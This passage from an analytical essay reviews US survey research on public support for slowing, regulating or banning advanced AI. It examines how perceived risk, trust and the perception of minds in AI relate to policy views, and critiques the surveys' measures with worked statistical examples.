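| Public campaigns to slow AI development | 71% |
| Government regulation that slows AI development | 71% |
| Global ban on sentient AI | 69.5% (supplement), 61.5% (main wave) |
| Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% |
| Global ban on data centers large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | 64.4% |
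| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | 62.9% |
| Welfare standards for robots and AIs | 43% |
| Legal rights for sentient AI | 37.7% |

Apart from the pause, the supplement's percentages leave out people who had no opinion, so they overstate the share of all Americans in favor.

Some of the support also comes from people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they read. The supplement included the opposite statement too, and 37 percent agreed that they oppose government regulation that slows AI development, while 71 percent agreed that they support it. These add up to 108 percent, so roughly 8 percent or more must have agreed with both. The effect on the average scores seems modest. On a scale from 1 to 7, the supporting statement averaged 4.90 and the opposing one 3.40, which becomes 4.60 when reversed (8 − 3.40). The difference is 0.30, so if the tendency raised both scores equally, it added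 about 0.15 points to each. The public still leaned toward regulation, but less than the 71 percent figure suggests.

The context of a question also seems to affect people's answers. Support for banning sentient AI was eight points higher in the supplement than in the main wave. With more than a thousand people in each survey, that gap is too large to be luck. Respondents in the main wave had been thinking about whether AIs deserve protection, while those in the supplement had been thinking about whether AI is safe. People may be less willing to ban a being when they have just considered its welfare. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two surveys.

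Question wording also affects what the answers mean in other ways. The ban on data centers covers those large enough to train AI "smarter than humans". Few respondents can have known how large that is, so they were probably reacting to the idea of a machine smarter than themselves. Respondents asked about the pause read about an open letter in which technology leaders called for one. One version of the question mentioned the signatories' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and another mentioned critics who expected large benefits from AI research.

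Support varied little across the six restrictions on development (four bans on AI or its combination with humans, the data center ban and the pause), even though they cover things as different as sentient machines, cyborgs and data centers. This suggests that many people were expressing a general unease about advanced AI, whatever they pictured. Sentience Institute offers similar explanations for support for the bans on hybrids and enhanced humans, namely that people may see all advanced AI as risky, prefer things as they are, or feel that machines threaten what makes humans distinctive. The survey did not define "AI-enhanced humans", but respondents were presumably thinking of cyborgs rather than people with smart hearing aids.

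Fear was common too. In the supplement, 48 percent of those with an opinion agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 52 percent of all respondents were concerned that AI might end the human race. On the scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated the chance of harm to themselves at 4.39, to people in the US at 4.94 and to future generations at 5.07. Brookings describes the same tendency to see more risk for others with jobs, as more people worry about employment in general than about their own livelihoods. About half of respondents, 49 percent, thought AI development was too fast, and only 2.5 percent thought it too slow. Among those who thought AI superintelligence would ever exist, the median guess was that it would arrive within five years, so a ban on it would have seemed relevant to the near future.

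### Fear on one side, minds and trust on the other

In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) averaged the supplement's answers into indexes and calculated the correlations between them. The attitudes formed two clusters. In one, perceived threat, support for the three bans in the AI Caution index, and a sense of existential risk were positively correlated. The existential risk index combined the statement about extinction with the importance of AI safety and doubts that humanity will be able to control powerful AI.

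The other cluster contained trust in AI, positive emotions such as awe and compassion, concern for how people treat AIs, and how much of a mind people saw in large language models. People who scored higher in this cluster tended to score lower in the fear cluster. Those who saw more of a mind in language models felt less threatened by AI, were less inclined to support the bans, and were more inclined to support a "bill of rights" for sentient AI. The belief that AIs should be subservient to humans had no clear relation to either cluster.

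The humanlike picture therefore appears to go with a relaxed attitude and the calculator picture with support for bans. We would expect the opposite if people feared AI because they imagined it as humanlike. The pattern also seems to conflict with the experiments on the fictional assistant Corion, in which people who read that it was autonomous expected more harm from AI.

One reason to be cautious about the survey result is that the questions covered two different kinds of machine. Those about minds concerned language models that existed in 2023, "like ChatGPT". Those about threat concerned "robots/AIs", which the survey defined to include virtual copies of human brains and machines that may exist only in the future. Someone could rate ChatGPT's mind near zero and still be very worried about what companies will build next, while someone else could enjoy talking to ChatGPT and never think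 about the future. Their answers would not mean that they picture a single machine as both mindless and threatening, or as both thoughtful and safe.

Familiarity with AI may also explain part of the link, since frequent users tend to credit AI with more of a mind and to like it more. Fear could affect the ratings too, because people may be reluctant to credit something they dislike with admirable qualities. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that caution may reduce the perception of minds as easily as perceiving minds may reduce caution, and they call for experiments.

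Between the 2021 and 2023 main waves, Anthis and colleagues found that mind perception, moral concern for AI and perceived threat all increased, and people became more opposed to building such systems. Support for legal rights for sentient AI barely changed, from 37.2 to 37.7 percent. Mind perception and perceived threat therefore rose together nationally, even though people in the supplement who saw more of a mind in AI were less afraid of it. These findings are compatible, because news about powerful chatbots may have made nearly everyone think AI both cleverer and more dangerous, while enthusiasts continued to rate its mind higher and its dangers lower than other people did.

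In the supplement, people who agreed that "reality matches science fiction" perceived slightly more risk from AI, but they trusted it noticeably more and had more positive emotions toward it. These results also give little support to the idea that science fiction simply frightens people.

### What the mind score mixes together

The biggest problem with the link between seeing a mind in AI and fearing it less is how the survey measured minds. For the supplement, the researchers added ten capacities to the four in the main AIMS survey and averaged all 14 into one score. "Being friendly with humans" and "seeking power" both raise that score, so someone who thinks ChatGPT is a loyal helper can get the same score as someone who thinks it is plotting.

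In the researchers' factor analysis, dividing the 14 capacities into three groups fitted respondents' answers best. The numbers in the table are loadings, which show how strongly each capacity belongs to its group. A loading near 0 means hardly at all, and one near 1 means very strongly.

| Group | Capacities and their loadings |
|---|---|
| Cognitive and cooperative | maintaining human-safe goals (0.87), being rational (0.85), being friendly with humans (0.85), thinking analytically (0.79), upholding human values (0.73), understanding human values (0.72), situational awareness (0.66), controlling themselves (0.50) |
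| Self-directed | seeking power (0.86), having their own motivations (0.85), deciding their own goals (0.74) |
| Feeling | having feelings (0.67), experiencing emotions (0.64) |

Self-awareness was linked almost equally to the cooperative group (0.39) and the self-directed group (0.38). The cooperative group accounted for 39 percent of the variation in the answers, the self-directed group for 22 percent and feeling for 12 percent.

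Friendliness was associated with rationality, not with feelings. More importantly for AI safety, seeking power was associated with having one's own goals, and also not with feelings. At least some respondents could apparently picture a language model wanting power without picturing it having emotions, which is close to the unfeeling optimizer that safety researchers describe.

An average across these groups of capacities can hide differences in what people think. Suppose two respondents rate each capacity from 0 to 100. Ann thinks language models are clever and helpful but have no will or feelings. She gives 80 to the nine cooperative capacities (including self-awareness), 10 to the three self-directed ones and 10 to the two feelings. Her average is (9 × 80 + 3 × 10 + 2 × 10) / 14 = 55. Ben thinks the models are unreliable, ambitious and moody, and gives the same three groups 40, 90 and 70.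 His average is (9 × 40 + 3 × 90 + 2 × 70) / 14 = 55. On the index, they have the same picture of AI, although Ben has much more reason to want a ban.

It can also reverse the direction of a relationship. Suppose that caution has a correlation of −0.3 with the cooperative group, 0.3 with the self-directed group and 0 with feeling. For simplicity, suppose too that the three groups are unrelated to each other, equally spread out, and that each person answers every question within a group alike. The correlation between caution and the average of all 14 would then be

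(9 × (−0.3) + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0) / √(9² + 3² + 2²) ≈ −0.19.

People who think AI has a will of its own are more cautious. Averaging all the items hides this and makes people who see a mind in AI look less cautious, because there are three times as many cooperative items as self-directed ones.

Several of its items also come close to asking whether AI is safe. Respondents who believe that language models maintain "human-safe goals" and uphold human values are already saying that the models pose little danger, so we would expect them to feel less threatened. The choice of items may therefore partly explain why the supplement finds that people who attribute minds to AI fear it less.

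This could be checked without a new survey because the Sentience Institute has published the data. Researchers would replace the single mind score with separate scores for the cooperative, self-directed and feeling capacities. They would use all three together to predict perceived threat and support for each policy, adjusting for age, politics and how often people use AI. The policies would need to be analyzed separately because a person who sees feelings in ChatGPT might support a ban on sentient AI and have no opinion on data centers. With 1,099 people, the analysis would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a simple correlation of about 0.08, but the overlap between the three scores would make their separate effects harder to detect.

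If people with higher self-directed scores were more afraid of AI and more supportive of restrictions, while people with higher cooperative scores were less so, the apparent conflict with the Corion experiments would largely disappear. This would still be a correlation, and it wouldn't show whether the picture or the policy view came first. Ben, for example, might see ambition in ChatGPT because he already wanted a ban.

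### Fear, trust and support for restrictions

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, studied the same 1,099 people to find out what predicts support for restricting AI. They averaged the answers on regulation and public campaigns into a score for support for slowing AI development. A second score measured support for bans on smarter-than-human AI, large data centers and sentient AI. Unlike the AI Caution index, this score leaves out cyborgs and includes the powerful systems that worry safety researchers.

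Their measure of perceived risk combined the three questions on harm to oneself, Americans and future generations with the one on extinction. It correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI and at 0.64 with support for bans. These correlations are strong for an opinion survey, and much stronger than any the researchers found for age, gender or politics.

Bullock and colleagues used regression to separate the predictors. It estimates how much policy support changes with each factor when the others stay the same. The table gives their results, adjusted for demographic differences and exposure to AI. A coefficient of 0.49 means that people one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were on average 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for slowing AI.

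| Predictor | Slowing AI development | Banning some kinds of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI itself | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Demographic differences and exposure to AI explained 8 percent of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6 percent for bans. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to 28 and 20 percent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 percent for both. Once perceived risk was included, the link between trust in companies and opposition to bans disappeared, probably because people who trust the companies expect less harm from AI and so are less interested in bans.

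Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government favor regulation. This is easy to misunderstand, because the simple correlations show no such pattern. Their index of trust in government was almost uncorrelated with support for slowing AI (−0.05) and for bans (−0.01). On the single question that asked directly about trust in governments, people with more trust were less supportive of both (−0.28 and −0.20).

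The positive coefficient appears because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies, and those who trust the companies tend to oppose slowing AI. Trust in government had a correlation of 0.50 with trust in companies, which in turn had a correlation of −0.41 with support for slowing AI. For two predictors, the standard formula gives a coefficient for trust in government of

(−0.05 − (−0.41 × 0.50)) / (1 − 0.50²) ≈ 0.21.

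So among people who trust the companies equally, those with more faith in the government are more supportive of slowing AI, but this is not true among Americans in general. A campaign for regulation that addressed only people who trust the government would be no more likely to reach supporters than one that addressed everybody.

The index also mixes trust with beliefs about power. Two of its three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI and to enforce the rules, and a person can believe that a government has power without trusting it. When respondents rated their trust in various parts of the AI ecosystem, from training data to companies, they gave governments the lowest average rating, 3.09 out of 7. Most still supported regulation, perhaps because they trusted companies only slightly more, at 3.42.

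The same questionnaire measured perceived risk and support for policies, so people who agree with everything could have produced some of the link between them, but not much of it. If that habit were strong, the same people would also have agreed with "I trust chatbots", and trust in AI would have risen with perceived risk. Instead, trust and perceived risk had a correlation of −0.43.

It is harder to tell whether fear produces support for bans. People may want a ban because they expect harm, or may say they expect harm to justify a ban they already want. The Corion experiments help only a little, since making an assistant autonomous raised perceived harm slightly and had no reliable effect on caution. They also included no questions about slowing AI or banning smarter-than-human systems, the policies for which fear matters most in the survey.

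Bullock and colleagues found that fear and trust go with policy views, but they did not include mind perception among their predictors, so their analysis does not show where the fear comes from. Researchers could add the three separate mind scores to the analysis in the same stepwise way. If the self-directed score predicted support for bans only until perceived risk was added, that would suggest that people who picture AI as a machine with its own goals want it banned because they expect harm from it.

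### If AI had experiences of its own

Another way to connect a picture with a policy is to ask people directly about an AI that fits the picture. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024, recruited through Prolific to match the population by sex, age, ethnicity and party. They asked the same questions of 582 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Only about 6 percent of the researchers who received an invitation took part, but the invitation did not name the topic, so those with strong views on machine consciousness had no special reason to accept.

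The survey defined subjective experience as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain. The median member of the public put the chance that an AI with subjective experience already existed at 5 percent, and the chance that one would exist by 2100 at 60 percent.

Each respondent saw seven statements about such an AI, chosen at random from 14. The table shows the percentages who agreed and disagreed with six of the 14. The remaining respondents were neutral or said they didn't know.

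| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public: agree / disagree | AI researchers: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it | 59 / 14 | 46 / 25 |
| It would be able to behave more morally toward humanity | 38 / 24 | 31 / 34 |
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 85 / 4 | 68 / 20 |
| Governments should pass regulation now | 66 / 17 | 41 / 40 |
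| Developers should never build it | 41 / 31 | 17 / 59 |
| Governments should ban it | 31 / 41 | 15 / 66 |

Most of the public thought that an AI with experiences would be more dangerous, which seems to favor the view that people fear a humanlike machine. Most also thought that AI would need subjective experience to match a skilled human as a fair judge (61 percent) or a therapist (68 percent), but only 20 percent thought this was necessary for accumulating vast wealth, and 33 percent for running a political campaign. So they did not think AI with experiences would be more dangerous because it would be more capable in every way. Most people accept that an unfeeling machine could acquire money and influence, and that ability would make a badly designed one dangerous. Perhaps they think feelings would give a machine a motive to use it.

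People may also assume that a machine with experiences would have a will of its own, as readers did in the Corion experiments. Before defining subjective experience, Dreksler and colleagues asked each person what one of three things requires: consciousness, sentience or agency. More than half of the public thought that sentience requires free will, motivation and intelligence, as well as emotions. Only 49 percent thought that it requires subjective experience, which philosophers usually treat as central to sentience. Many of the 61.5 or 69.5 percent of AIMS respondents who support a ban on sentient AI may therefore be objecting to a machine that decides for itself, even though the survey defined sentience more narrowly.

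Support for a ban was much lower in this survey (31 percent) than in AIMS (61.5 percent). Leaving out neutral and undecided respondents raises the 31 percent only to about 43. Several differences could account for the rest of the gap. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether governments should ban such AI, while AIMS respondents said whether they supported a global ban. Most of the other statements offered something milder, such as safeguards or regulation, which people worried about AI could support instead. The samples also differ, since people on Prolific tend to have more experience with AI than the general population. And an AI that only sees and hears from its own point of view may sound less disturbing than one that can suffer.

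The public's strong support for regulation could have several motives, such as protecting humanity from a feeling machine or protecting the machine from humanity. Dreksler and colleagues say they cannot separate these motives using their results, and the statement about safeguards did not specify whose safety was at stake.

Among the public, people who used generative AI more often were more supportive of building AI with subjective experience and more opposed to banning or discouraging it. They were also more likely to think that it would behave morally, and less likely to think it dangerous. The AIMS supplement found the same pattern, in which trust, positive feelings and seeing a mind in AI went together. But frequent users did not expect such AI to arrive significantly sooner than other people did, so their support doesn't seem to come from believing that machines are close to having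 experiences. They may like AI and assume that a more humanlike version would be as pleasant as the one they use. Among the researchers, frequent users differed significantly from the rest on only one of the 14 statements. They were more supportive of developers actively trying to build such systems.

### What predicts support for each policy

The table shows what these studies found about each policy. "Correlational" means that a factor was associated with support in a survey, "experimental" means that researchers changed how randomly chosen people pictured AI, and "untested" means that none of these studies reports a result. When a row lists several policies, the evidence comes from a combined score for them.

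| Policy | Goes with more support | Goes with less support | Effect of describing AI as autonomous or sentient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and campaigns to slow AI | perceived risk (correlational) | trust in AI and AI companies (correlational) | untested |
| Six-month pause | untested | untested | untested |
| Bans on smarter-than-human AI, large data centers and sentient AI | perceived risk (correlational) | trust in AI (correlational) | untested for the first two |
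| Bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids | perceived threat (correlational) | trust in AI, seeing a mind in language models (correlational) | no consistent effect (experimental) |
| Bill of rights for sentient AI | trust in AI, seeing a mind in language models (correlational) | perceived threat (correlational) | untested |
| Regulating AI with subjective experience now | religiosity (correlational) | right-wing views (correlational) | untested |
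| Banning AI with subjective experience | religiosity (correlational) | frequent use of generative AI (correlational) | untested |

Only two rows of the table cover seeing a mind in AI, and both use the average of 14 capacities that mixes friendliness with a desire for power. The only experimental row uses an index of three bans, two of them about altering human bodies. There is good evidence that fearful people are more supportive of the policies closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers, such as slowing development or banning smarter-than-human systems, but almost no evidence about what they picture when they are afraid.

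Politics may also matter more now than when researchers collected these figures, because once a proposal is tied to a party, people may follow the party whatever they think AI is. Nearly all the figures date from 2023 and 2024, before members of Congress introduced the 2026 bills on advanced AI. Respondents judged one-sentence proposals that named no sponsors, costs or opponents. Even then, the word "ban" seemed to appeal to different people than the word "regulation". In the AIMS supplement, conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans before the researchers adjusted for perceived risk, while in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, people further to the right were less supportive of passing regulation now.

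No 2026 survey on regulation seems to have reported how respondents' pictures of AI relate to the rules they want. Researchers could start with the Sentience Institute's November 2026 survey, which asked whether any current AIs are sentient, and compare those answers with the same people's views on specific policies.
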